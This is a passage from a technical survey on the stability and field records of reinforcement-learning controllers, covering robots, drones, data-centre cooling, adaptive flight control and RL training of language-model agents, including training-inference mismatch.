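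Oscillation also heats the motors. The current in an electric motor produces heat roughly in proportion to the square of the torque, so a torque that alternates between +20 and −20 newton metres produces as much heat as a steady 20, even if it moves nothing. A robot may have to reduce power to protect a hot motor, which can shrink the region of attraction. In the system s' = 2s + a, lowering the motor limit from 1 to 0.8 moves the edge of the region from 1 to 0.8. A robot with hot motors may therefore fall after a disturbance it could have survived when they were cool.

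Aggressive policies can look better than gentle ones in a simulator that ignores heat. Fu and colleagues compared their policy with HoST, an earlier controller for standing up after a fall, in 1,000 simulated falls. HoST succeeded slightly more often (99.9% against 98.3%) and took less time (1.6 seconds against 2.0). But its joints did more than three times as much mechanical work, and its peak torque reached the motors' limit in nearly every run.

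Delays can destabilise real machines as well as simulated ones. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) defines the *delay margin* as the largest measurement delay at which the closed loop is still stable. Engineers can measure it on the machine itself. They start the machine near its target, feed the policy delayed observations and check whether the state settles, then repeat the test with a longer or shorter delay. The method needs no equations, but it brings the machine to the edge of instability, and the result applies only near that target.

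### Action smoothing and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to filter the actions. Suppose a filter averages each new command with the one before, so that the system s' = 2s + a receives

a = 0.5 · (previous action) + 0.5 · (−1.5s).

From s = 1, with no previous action, the state moves through 1.25, 1.19, 0.83, 0.26 and −0.37, then swings back and forth without settling. The unfiltered policy would have halved the error at every step. Changing the 1.5 does not help, because the growth factors of the filtered system always multiply to 1, so they cannot both be smaller than 1. If the previous action counts for only 20%, the system settles, but the error shrinks by about 37% per step instead of 50%. A filter in effect adds delay. The 2026 paper on action Jacobian penalties likewise warns that filtering greatly weakens a robot's response to disturbances.

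Most researchers who train walking robots subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes quickly. The policy can then learn to be smooth and stable at once, but they have to tune the size of the penalty by hand for each task. Other methods penalise the network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. This reduces its sensitivity to noise but can also suppress reactions that the robot needs.

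Ahn and colleagues penalise only changes between consecutive actions and increase the penalty during training. The algorithm minimises

usual loss + (n/N) · λ · (average squared change in action),

where n is the number of steps so far, N is the total number planned and λ sets the final strength. They also explain why this helps against sensor noise. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and therefore towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the penalty term. This protects against noise only if states that look alike tend to share next states, an assumption that held up in most of their tests.

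Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, the method reduced oscillation by 63% on average. On the three walking and hopping tasks, it was the only one of six smoothing methods that never lowered the average reward. LipsNet++, which limits the network's sensitivity in every direction, lowered the reward of a two-legged walker by about a third. A four-legged robot trained with SAC earned 30% less reward than without smoothing when the full penalty applied from the start of training, but 16% more when the penalty increased gradually. Ahn and colleagues also report less oscillation on the physical arm without a loss of task performance.

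### Walking robots and humanoids

Published trials of legged robots are often short. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on controlled falling often reports only a few runs, which may not reflect how well a policy usually performs. Fu and colleagues reported their trials more thoroughly, logging every kick they gave the Tiangong humanoid. They used a single policy for standing, walking, running and getting up, and did not adjust it on the robot.

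| Outcome of the kick | While standing | While walking | While running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| Fell and got up again | 34 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Protective shutdown | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 | 68 |

The robot got up after all 38 falls in which the policy stayed in control, usually within three or four seconds. This puts its failure rate for such falls below 8%, with 95% confidence. In one simulated test, the failure rate was 3.2%. A real robot with that rate would have a 29% chance of recovering from 38 falls in a row, so there were too few falls to tell whether the hardware does better or worse than the simulation.

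In 9 of the 68 attempts (13%), the impact triggered the robot's hardware protection, which shut the robot down so the policy could not continue. The simulated tests did not include such shutdowns, so their success rate of about 97% does not account for this kind of failure. In a warehouse, a robot that shuts down on the floor needs help even if its policy could have got it back up.

The table does not show that walking makes the robot steadier than standing. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, and the trials on the standing robot were meant to test how it gets up, so the experimenters had a reason to knock it over. The simulated pushes were probably much harder than the kicks. They lasted 0.3 seconds at 1,600 to 2,000 newtons, enough to change the speed of a free body of the robot's weight by 7 to 9 m/s.

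Fu and colleagues also ran the robot outdoors for about ten minutes in total, with randomly chosen speeds and directions, and it did not fall. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the robot falls no more than once every 3.3 minutes on average. The strictest part of the failure-rate calculation for safety functions described earlier required millions of hours.

Company reports often contain less information. Figure says that its walking policy withstands pushes and changes in friction. Its video shows ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same network, which is useful evidence that the policy tolerates small differences between robots of one model. But the post does not give the number of runs, hours or falls, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Figure also writes that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots, but training alone does not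 guarantee that it will work on those either.

### Drones

Successes are easier to count in drone trials, because each flight either reaches its goal or does not. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a drone made 20 flights through an outdoor arena and a dense stand of trees without a crash. Together, the flights covered 589 m but lasted less than five minutes.

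*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drone tests on a 15 m indoor course where researchers rearranged the obstacles before each flight. They flew the drone ten times at each combination of target speed and difficulty, and it succeeded every time in the two easiest of the four environments. They also tested it against moving obstacles, which were not part of its training. It avoided a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten real flights, but succeeded in only 64 of 100 simulated flights among many moving obstacles. The real-world score was higher because the test was easier, so it is not evidence of a smaller gap between simulation and reality.

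The drone in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) was tested in three indoor arenas. It succeeded in all 5 flights among simple poles, but in only 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in the two arenas with plants, screens and towers of blocks. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered pockets, where the drone had also failed in simulation. The drone chose an action only 13.3 times a second, so at 3 m/s it would travel 23 cm between decisions.

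The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming that the flights in each row are independent and equally difficult.

| Test | Flights | Successes | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor arena and trees | 20 | 20 | 14% |
| One moving obstacle | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| Three cluttered arenas | 17 | 14 | 40% |
| Racing track (SkyDreamer) | 6 | 5 | 58% |

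Even these limits are optimistic for a drone in service, since researchers choose the weather, the battery charge and the moment of take-off.

### Robot arms and learning on the robot

An arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, so trials measure whether it finishes its task and how smoothly it moves. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compares two methods, Po-Dec and ZPRL, over 20 runs each of placing an orange. At a similar average speed, ZPRL halved the acceleration of the arm's hand and reduced its *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 47%. The comparison includes failed runs, so neither method looks smoother because its worst runs were left out. Smoother motion should reduce wear, but it is not enough to show closed-loop stability.

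Some robot arms continue to learn on the real machine, which avoids the sim-to-real gap but requires people nearby. Wu and colleagues describe several approaches. HIL-SERL lets a person take over when the robot makes a mistake and learns from the corrections. RL-100 is a pipeline for training on real robots at a larger scale. Others, such as RLT and EXPO-FT, start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. RLT leaves this model unchanged and trains a small actor-critic on a compressed version of the model's internal data. EXPO-FT adjusts the model together with a second policy that edits the model's actions.

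According to Wu and colleagues, RLT and EXPO-FT clearly improve performance on several precise tasks. However, the evidence comes from a few single-arm set-ups, with human supervision and demonstrations made for each task. Wu and colleagues attribute this narrow range mainly to unstable value estimates, the problem their own method addresses.

They tested that method on four kinds of robot, with ten runs each. An arm aligned an object precisely in all ten runs, a wheeled robot got a ball into a goal in six, a four-legged robot completed a slalom in eight, and a humanoid walked to a ball and kicked it in all ten. Training budgets ranged from 20,000 steps for the arm to 150,000 for the humanoid. The successful policies were also fast. In a typical run, the humanoid needed 210 steps, compared with 313 for the demonstrator.

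A final success rate does not measure how much human work the training took. At ten steps a second, 20,000 steps take about 33 minutes, or 100 attempts of 20 seconds each, and a person or a machine has to put the objects back after each attempt. Human takeovers also change what the trial can show about stability. If a person always steps in before the arm jams, the data don't show what the policy would have done next. A fair comparison of such methods would therefore need the number of takeovers and resets during training, and a success rate from runs without human help.

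### Testing a stability analysis on real hardware

A few studies have compared a stability analysis of a trained policy with the behaviour of the real apparatus. Xu and Tran estimated regions of attraction for their two cart policies by simulating 80,979 starting states in the detailed model. A start counted as successful if the pole was nearly upright at the end of 40 seconds and the cart had never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre. The policy that worked in the laboratory succeeded from 57% of these states, and the policy that failed there succeeded from 20%. Xu and Tran concentrated their samples around earlier successes, so these percentages do not measure the volumes of the regions.

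The ranking agrees with the laboratory results, but the estimate did not predict the failures. In simulation, the weaker policy could balance the pole from a start close to upright, but on the real cart it could not settle from there. A large region of attraction was a sign of robustness here, but it did not guarantee that the real cart would settle from the states inside it. Xu and Tran suspect that friction on the cart, which the simplified model left out, explains much of the difference. In their calculations, the weaker policy was more sensitive to friction.

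*Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) replaces the trained network with a simple polynomial approximation and uses Lyapunov analysis to calculate how far the machine's physical parameters can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. Experiments on the real hardware agreed with the analysis over a wide range of states and parameters, without further training of the network. Testing this range gives stronger evidence than testing one setting. However, a proof about the approximation applies to the network only if the approximation error is small enough.

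The most informative experiments test values on both sides of a predicted stability limit. For s' = gs + a under the policy a = −1.5s, the theory predicts a limit of g = 2.5. If the real machine settles at g = 2.4 and diverges at g = 2.6, the prediction is good. If an engineer tests only values up to 2.0, a much cruder theory would also fit the results.

In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) recompute a policy's region of attraction after a motor weakens or shifts in its mount, so that engineers who have measured the error can decide whether to keep the policy. In simulations of a small satellite and an underwater vehicle, no trajectory left its estimated region. They verified the region formally only for rotation about a single axis, and otherwise relied on sampling and a search for counterexamples. They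 also had to correct each policy before the analysis, because training does not make a policy hold the system exactly at its target.

For humanoids, experiments are well ahead of theory. In *Chasing Stability*, Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a control Lyapunov function into the reward and trained a Unitree G1 to run. The real robot ran on a treadmill and outdoors and withstood disturbances to its torso and feet. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) later proved that the optimal policy for this kind of reward is exponentially stable, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, up to a constant factor. If a learned policy's actions stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, the error remains bounded.

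The proof assumes that a suitable Lyapunov function exists and that penalties on effort are small enough. It treats the target as a single point and does not cover the sudden changes in speed when a foot strikes the ground. It also does not show how close a trained network comes to the optimal policy, so the evidence that the running robot is stable still comes from the trials.

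## Records from machines and plants in service

Robot trials usually last minutes, but learned controllers have run some cooling plants for months or years, while the weather, the load and the equipment changed. Most of these plants have a *fallback controller*, a simpler, well-understood one that takes over if the learned controller breaks a limit.

### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

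When a learned policy controls cooling, its mistakes take effect slowly because a room warms up over minutes. One decision every five minutes is often enough, and a fallback has time to act.

In 2016 Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to its data-centre operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a successor was controlling the cooling directly at several sites by August 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions with uncertain predictions and chose the most efficient remaining action that met the safety limits. The local control system then checked that action again. If the learned controller broke a limit, the plant went back to its ordinary rules, and operators could also switch back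 at any time. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, although this reduced the energy savings.

The plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch and about 30% less nine months later. This compares the plants with their own past, so other changes during that time may explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the plants fell back on their rules. Google's better-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy, comes from the earlier system, which made recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to that figure's lack of peer review and reproducibility.

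*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public record might equally describe predictive control. However, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their algorithm reinforcement learning and say it is similar to Google's. Many of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and others at Trane, a maker of building controls.

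The team tested this algorithm, BCOOLER, for three months at each of two sites, a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the other site. This is the most careful comparison among the cooling records, and the baseline was strong because engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. The savings were smaller on hot days with high loads, when the equipment has little spare capacity, and the tests did not cover a full year.

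The software could guarantee that BCOOLER stayed within the 59 limits on its actions. BCOOLER also had 24 limits on measurements such as water temperature, which it could stay within only if its predictions were right. It broke the measurement limits about as often as Trane's rules did. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers.

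Trane's rules took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. A Trane operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on. Conflicting limits sometimes left no permitted action, and sensors stuck, jumped or gave impossible readings. Luo and colleagues mention such takeovers but do not report how many there were.

The team also found that the plant's old records were poor training data. Trane's rules rarely varied their settings, so the model learned to predict energy use from the weather and load rather than from the actions. Control engineers would call this a lack of persistent excitation. The team eventually trained the model only on data from BCOOLER, which tried promising but uncertain actions 5% of the time, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rules.

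In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on historical records. They added assumptions from physics to help the model handle situations missing from the data. In 2024 the policy ran air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours in total. The operator at first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them.

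Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14–21% over the standard feedback controllers and no safety violations. The savings apply only to the air-cooling units, which used about 4–6% as much electricity as the servers. The best result lowered this ratio from 4.3% to 3.4% in one room. In the main comparison, the baseline for each room covers only 14 hours on two days in May, while the longest tests ran between September and November. If violations occur at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without a violation shows with 95% confidence that they happen less than once every 670 hours, or about four weeks.

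Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the longest documented pilot. Meta trained the policy in a physics simulator because learning on the live plant could have caused overheating. Since 2021, the policy has set the airflow target in one of the company's data-centre regions, while other control loops handle temperature and humidity. On average it reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within the specified range. The company does not describe a fallback or report any takeovers.

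### Balloons, plasmas and traffic

Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could not steer, so they had to climb or descend to find a wind that blew in a useful direction. Bellemare and colleagues described a learned controller for this task in *Nature* in 2020. It chose between climbing, descending and staying level, and it did not learn in flight. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, balloons under the learned policy spent 79% of the time within 50 km of their station, compared with 72% under Loon's previous algorithm. The team also used the policy at other locations around the world. In a simulator that Google later released, safety rules override commands that would take a balloon too low, overstress its envelope or drain its battery. These overrides cannot keep a balloon near its station when every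 available wind blows the wrong way.

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. A vertically stretched plasma is unstable and moves into the wall unless it is controlled. In a 2022 *Nature* paper, Degrave and colleagues used a policy trained in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy chose coil voltages 10,000 times a second and held plasmas in several shapes. A conventional controller created each plasma before the policy took over. The experiments lasted seconds at most, so they provide little evidence about wear or drift. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues still listed significant drawbacks of reinforcement learning compared with traditional controllers, including a lasting error in the plasma's properties. They tested improved policies on TCV and presented them as a step towards routine use.

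On a busy road, a small change in speed can grow as it passes from car to car. If each driver slows by 10% more than the driver in front, a dip in speed is 6.7 times as large after 20 cars. If one car in every 20 passes on only a tenth of the dip, the dip instead shrinks by about 39% over each group of 20. The CIRCLES project tested this with 100 cars on a motorway near Nashville in November 2022, using policies trained in simulation. The policies adjusted speed within limits on the gap to the car ahead, and a human driver could take over. The researchers reported signs of 15–20% lower fuel use around their cars, but traffic differs from day to day, and the test lasted only a week.

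| System | Type of record | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Routine service | In use in 2018 |
| Meta data centres | Pilot, then wider use | Extension to existing sites under way in September 2024 |
| BCOOLER | Two field experiments | Ended |
| Data centre in China | Experiments | Ran from January to December 2024 |
| Loon balloons | Experiment and service flights | Ended |
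| TCV tokamak | Experiments | Further tests by 2023 |
| Nashville traffic | Field experiment | Ended in 2022 |

In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described Google's system in the present tense, which is only weak evidence that it still runs. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage.

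### What operators leave out

Operators decide which results to publish, and a company whose pilot wasted energy has little reason to write about it, so the published savings probably overstate what a typical site would achieve. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) points out that research papers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy a plant actually saves.

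A fallback also hides how the policy would have performed alone. Suppose a policy would overheat a room once every 200 hours, but the fallback steps in each time. After 2,000 hours, the record shows no overheating and about ten takeovers. If the record left out the takeovers, this policy would look the same as one that never needed help. The record is still good evidence about the policy and fallback together, which is what the operator has installed, but it does not justify removing the fallback or using the policy on a machine that has none.

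### How a plant changes after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four sources of non-stationarity after deployment:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when sending a driver across town changes where drivers are available.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons or wear.
- The goals change, for example because of a new regulation.
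- Situations arise that training never covered.

BCOOLER's plants changed in several of these ways. Dirt and mineral deposits reduced the chillers' performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The limit in the pipe was 45°F, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce 47°F in the pipe and exceed the limit until the model relearned.

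A fixed policy can keep working for a while as the system slowly changes. Suppose wear raises the coefficient g in s' = gs + a by 0.01 a month, starting from 2. The policy a = −1.5s at first halves the error at each step. After 40 months it removes only 10% per step, and after 50 months it no longer brings the system back. An operator who measures how quickly the system recovers from disturbances could detect this decline years before the policy fails, but could not predict a failure caused by a sudden change, such as a recalibrated sensor, in this way.

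### The X-15-3 accident

A controller that adjusts itself to such changes can also fail. The earliest prominent warning came on 15 November 1967, when the third X-15, an American rocket plane, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's flight controller, the MH-96, used adaptive control. It adjusted only its *gains*, which set how strongly it responded to an error, like k in a = −ks. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it did not learn from a reward.

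The X-15 needed high gains in thin air, where its control surfaces had little effect, and lower gains in dense air. Its MH-96 controller raised the gains until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then kept the gains near that level. To see why the gains had to fall in denser air, suppose an error s becomes s' = 2s + ba at the next step, where a is the control action and b is the effect of the controls. With b = 1, the policy a = −1.5s halves the error. If denser air raises b to 2.2, the same policy multiplies the error by −1.3, so the plane swings back and forth by growing amounts.

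During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the flight controls. The plane turned away from its direction of travel, and investigators thought that Adams had misread an instrument and might have been disoriented. At about 70 km and five times the speed of sound, the plane went into a spin. Adams recovered from it, but the MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented the controller from lowering the pitch gain as the plane fell into denser air. The pitching became more violent until the plane broke apart.

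The adaptive controller was therefore one of several causes of the accident. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the accident in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* in 2010 and noted that the controller, the MH-96, had been designed without a proof of stability. In their simulations, a later type of adaptive controller, based on a Lyapunov function, kept the aircraft stable under severe failures. These results support the newer design, but simulations cannot establish that it would have saved Adams.

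### Why adaptive controllers failed around 1980

By 1980 several groups had proved that adaptive controllers could keep linear systems stable. Most of the proofs assumed that the model had the right form and that there were no lasting disturbances. Egardt showed in 1979 that even bounded disturbances could cause instability. From 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed that controllers covered by the proofs could also fail when the model left out fast dynamics, such as the lag of a motor.

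The adaptive controller from the earlier example, which adjusts k so that each step halves the error, has the first problem. Suppose g is 2 and k starts at its ideal value of 1.5, but a constant push adds 0.1 to the state at every step. The push keeps each new state above the intended half of the previous one, so the controller keeps raising k. With k fixed at 1.5, the state would settle at 0.2. As k rises, the state moves closer to the target, down to about 0.05, but after a little over 500 steps k passes 3 and the loop becomes unstable. Any further jolt can then start a growing oscillation.

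A motor's lag lowers the gain at which this happens. In the earlier example with one step of delay, no value of k stabilised the target. An adaptive controller that raises k to reduce its error can therefore make a slightly delayed system unstable, even though its model predicts no instability.

Vernade and colleagues list several remedies that researchers developed:

- *Normalisation* limits the size of each update. The update rule in the example does this by dividing by 1 + s², but that did not stop k from drifting.
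- A *dead zone* stops the updates while the gap is small enough for disturbances to explain it. If the controller ignores gaps of up to 0.1, k stays at 1.5 in the example.
- *Projection* keeps the parameters within a range chosen in advance, such as 1.2 to 2.8 for k.
- *Leakage* pulls the parameters a little towards a default value at every step.

Projection and leakage keep the parameters bounded, but they can leave a lasting error whose size depends on unknown quantities. Vernade and colleagues cite a recent method that combines a dead zone with stronger suppression of disturbances and can make this error as small as the engineer chooses.

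### Should policies in service keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward in service and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They acknowledge that the balloon and tokamak policies were fixed, but attribute their success to accurate simulators, stable conditions or short deployments.

The best commercial evidence for learning in service comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which began updating its driver-matching policy from live results in 2021. Lyft first tested the system by switching back and forth between policies, and estimates that it adds more than $30 million in revenue a year. The other commercial example is Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. A version trained on live feedback showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted suggestions 28% more often.

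Cursor updates its model by releasing new versions, and it takes about two hours to release one and collect data for the next. This is evidence for frequent redeployment as much as for continuous learning. A poor suggestion or a badly matched driver also does far less damage than an unstable machine.

Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. They let one agent learn for 250,000 steps, saved its policy every 30,000 steps, and ran the saved versions without updates. Without rust, the saved versions eventually did as well as the learning agent. With rust, they fell behind because the friction increased too much between saves. Saving versions more often would probably have narrowed the gap.

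The main argument for fixed policies is that an engineer can test or certify a fixed version and return to it if its successor fails. BCOOLER retrained its model every day, so no single version ran long enough to build up its own record. Its savings of 9% and 13% are therefore evidence about the whole process of retraining and control. A network that keeps training can also lose plasticity, and European law imposes extra requirements on systems that keep learning.

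Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, consider a fixed policy sufficient when there is an accurate simulator or plenty of interaction and the surroundings change little. For other settings, especially those involving people, they describe a repeated cycle in which an agent learns during deployment, then researchers analyse the data and revise the algorithm before deploying it again. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a cautious way to deploy a trained policy. Engineers test it offline, then with real hardware, and then in *shadow mode*, recording its decisions without carrying them out. They give it control in stages only after these tests.

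Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies still get worse as the world changes, and that relying on people to notice and retrain them has its own risks. The objection is fair, because a test covers only the plant's condition at the time. But when a chiller fouls over months, engineers have time to test a replacement policy. The case for continual learning is stronger where conditions change faster than people can test new policies, provided that mistakes do little harm or a fallback can contain them.

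*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches in a controller for hotel cooling. Each night the software trains a candidate policy on the building's own data, penalizing large departures from the current policy. It scores the candidate on days held out from training before using it, and staff can restore an earlier version by copying a file. Fixed rules limit valve movements to 10 percentage points per five-minute step, and learning cannot change these rules.

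The team retired an earlier version partly because its frozen policy could not adapt. That version's simulator was also flawed for some units. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so the simulator linked open valves with hot rooms instead of reproducing the cooling effect of opening a valve. This flaw makes the version's retirement less clear evidence against frozen policies. The new version has run on 104 units, but only in shadow mode, so it is not yet known whether it saves energy or keeps rooms comfortable.

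## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model agent reads a task, writes text and calls software tools such as a search engine or a database. The agent adds each tool's output to the text that the model reads before its next step, so the model and its tools form a closed loop, as a policy and its robot do. The state of this loop is a growing document instead of a list of positions and speeds.

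### How the training works

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips. The agent receives a request, such as a three-day trip for at most $1,400, and six tools that look up flights, restaurants, rooms and other details in a local database. At each step it writes its reasoning, calls one tool and reads the result. Software then checks the finished itinerary against common-sense rules and the user's limits, and the attempt succeeds only if the itinerary meets all of them.

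The models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which averaged about nine tool calls each. Reinforcement learning followed, mostly with an algorithm called GRPO. The agent makes eight attempts at each request, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Updates make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that request.

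A model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 19.7% of the travel requests in the test set after imitation and on 62.8% after reinforcement learning. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model without this training, succeeded on 11.8%. The training also lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.9% to 36.7%. With a reward that gave less partial credit, the model avoided this loss, averaging 42.9% on the benchmarks and succeeding on 58.9% of the travel requests.

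### Which kinds of stability apply

Most software agents have no target state from which a Lyapunov function could measure distance, but a few narrower ones allow a stability proof. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* cites other researchers who verified a Lyapunov function by computer for a cyber-defence agent that picks its next tool from a fixed list. Their proof assumes a deterministic system, so it does not cover a language model that samples its text at random.

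Part of the idea still applies without a distance, because we can still ask whether the loop corrects its own errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. If it never repairs mistakes, 63% of runs contain one after 100 steps. If it has a 20% chance of repairing an existing mistake at each step, only about 5% of runs contain one at any given moment, however long the task. This works only for mistakes that the agent can undo, which excludes deleting a record that has no backup.

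Learning stability applies fully to these agents, because training changes their network weights just as it changes a robot's. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* gives the weakest available definition of stability, which is of this kind. It calls a controller δ-stable if its average reward over the latest w episodes is never more than δ below its average over the previous w episodes. An agent that always fails meets this definition. So does one whose average reward drops by δ in every window, which with δ = 0.05 is a total drop of 0.5 after ten windows.

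The paper applied this idea to controllers that choose among 729 ways of instructing a frozen language model. In three of four runs, the reward drifted slightly downwards. The steepest decline was 0.0045 per episode, or about 0.27 over 60 episodes. If that decline was even, the reward fell by about 0.07 per window of 15 episodes, so the run would still count as stable for δ = 0.1. As the paper acknowledges, 60 episodes are too few to try each of the 729 options even once, so the runs are weak evidence of what longer training would do.

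Behavioural consistency requires no access to the training process, which makes it the easiest kind to measure from outside. The main definitions compare different things:

| Definition | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | Distance from the target at successive steps | Any task without such a distance |
| Reward that does not fall | Average reward in successive windows | Constant failure, slow decline |
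| Success on all of k attempts | Outcomes of repeated runs | Harm done on the way to a success |
| Robustness ratio | Success rate with and without a change | Changes that nobody tested |

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually runs on two programs. An inference engine generates the attempts quickly, and a training engine recomputes the probability of the generated text and updates the weights. Both load the same weights, but they add up numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right but 1,010 if the two fours are added first. The two engines therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same *token*, a word or piece of a word.

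*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the mismatch affects *mixture-of-experts* models most. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they use. The difference then spreads through all the later layers.

Most collapsed training runs have several possible causes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the training engine's by using a slower sampler that matches the engine exactly. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model learned mathematics with each sampler. With the standard sampler, its score on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the exact sampler,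 the score kept improving and reached 0.534. Only the sampler differed, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

The same paper found that a common warning sign, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from its previous version, can fail. In one run with a smaller model, this estimate looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was falling. Another check showed how updates can be wasted. Over the first ten steps of a run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction, compared with none when the exact sampler was used.

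The usual remedy, *importance sampling*, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by k = p/q, where p is the training engine's probability for the token and q is the inference engine's. This is right on average, but a few tokens with a huge k can dominate an update, so engineers cap k or discard such tokens. Yu and colleagues show that

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε,

where ε is the gap between the two engines in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)). A gap of ε = 1 gives k = 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 but k = 2.5 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap on k therefore acts mainly on tokens the model is unsure about. Their method caps ε instead, at the same level for every token with p up to 0.995 and more loosely above that. It had the highest average score among the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, though a higher score in mathematics is only indirect evidence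 of fewer collapses.

Tokens with a very small k can also make training collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces many collapses to one or a few tokens per sequence. The sampler gave these tokens a probability above 0.4, while the training engine gave them as little as 0.01. Importance sampling would reduce the weight of such a token to a fortieth. The LongCat-Next team filtered out these data after other approaches only delayed the collapse by a few steps.

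*Beyond Precision* (2026) leaves the mismatch in place and instead lowers the learning rate when the model's responses suddenly become longer, which the paper identifies as an early warning. This steadied training at several model sizes and led to better peak performance than importance sampling. The paper argues that the mismatch grows as noisy updates change the model, rather than being a fixed rounding error. This is compatible with the exact-sampler experiment, because if mismatch and noisy updates increase each other, engineers can stop the cycle by reducing either one.

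### Shrinking variety and unreliable rewards

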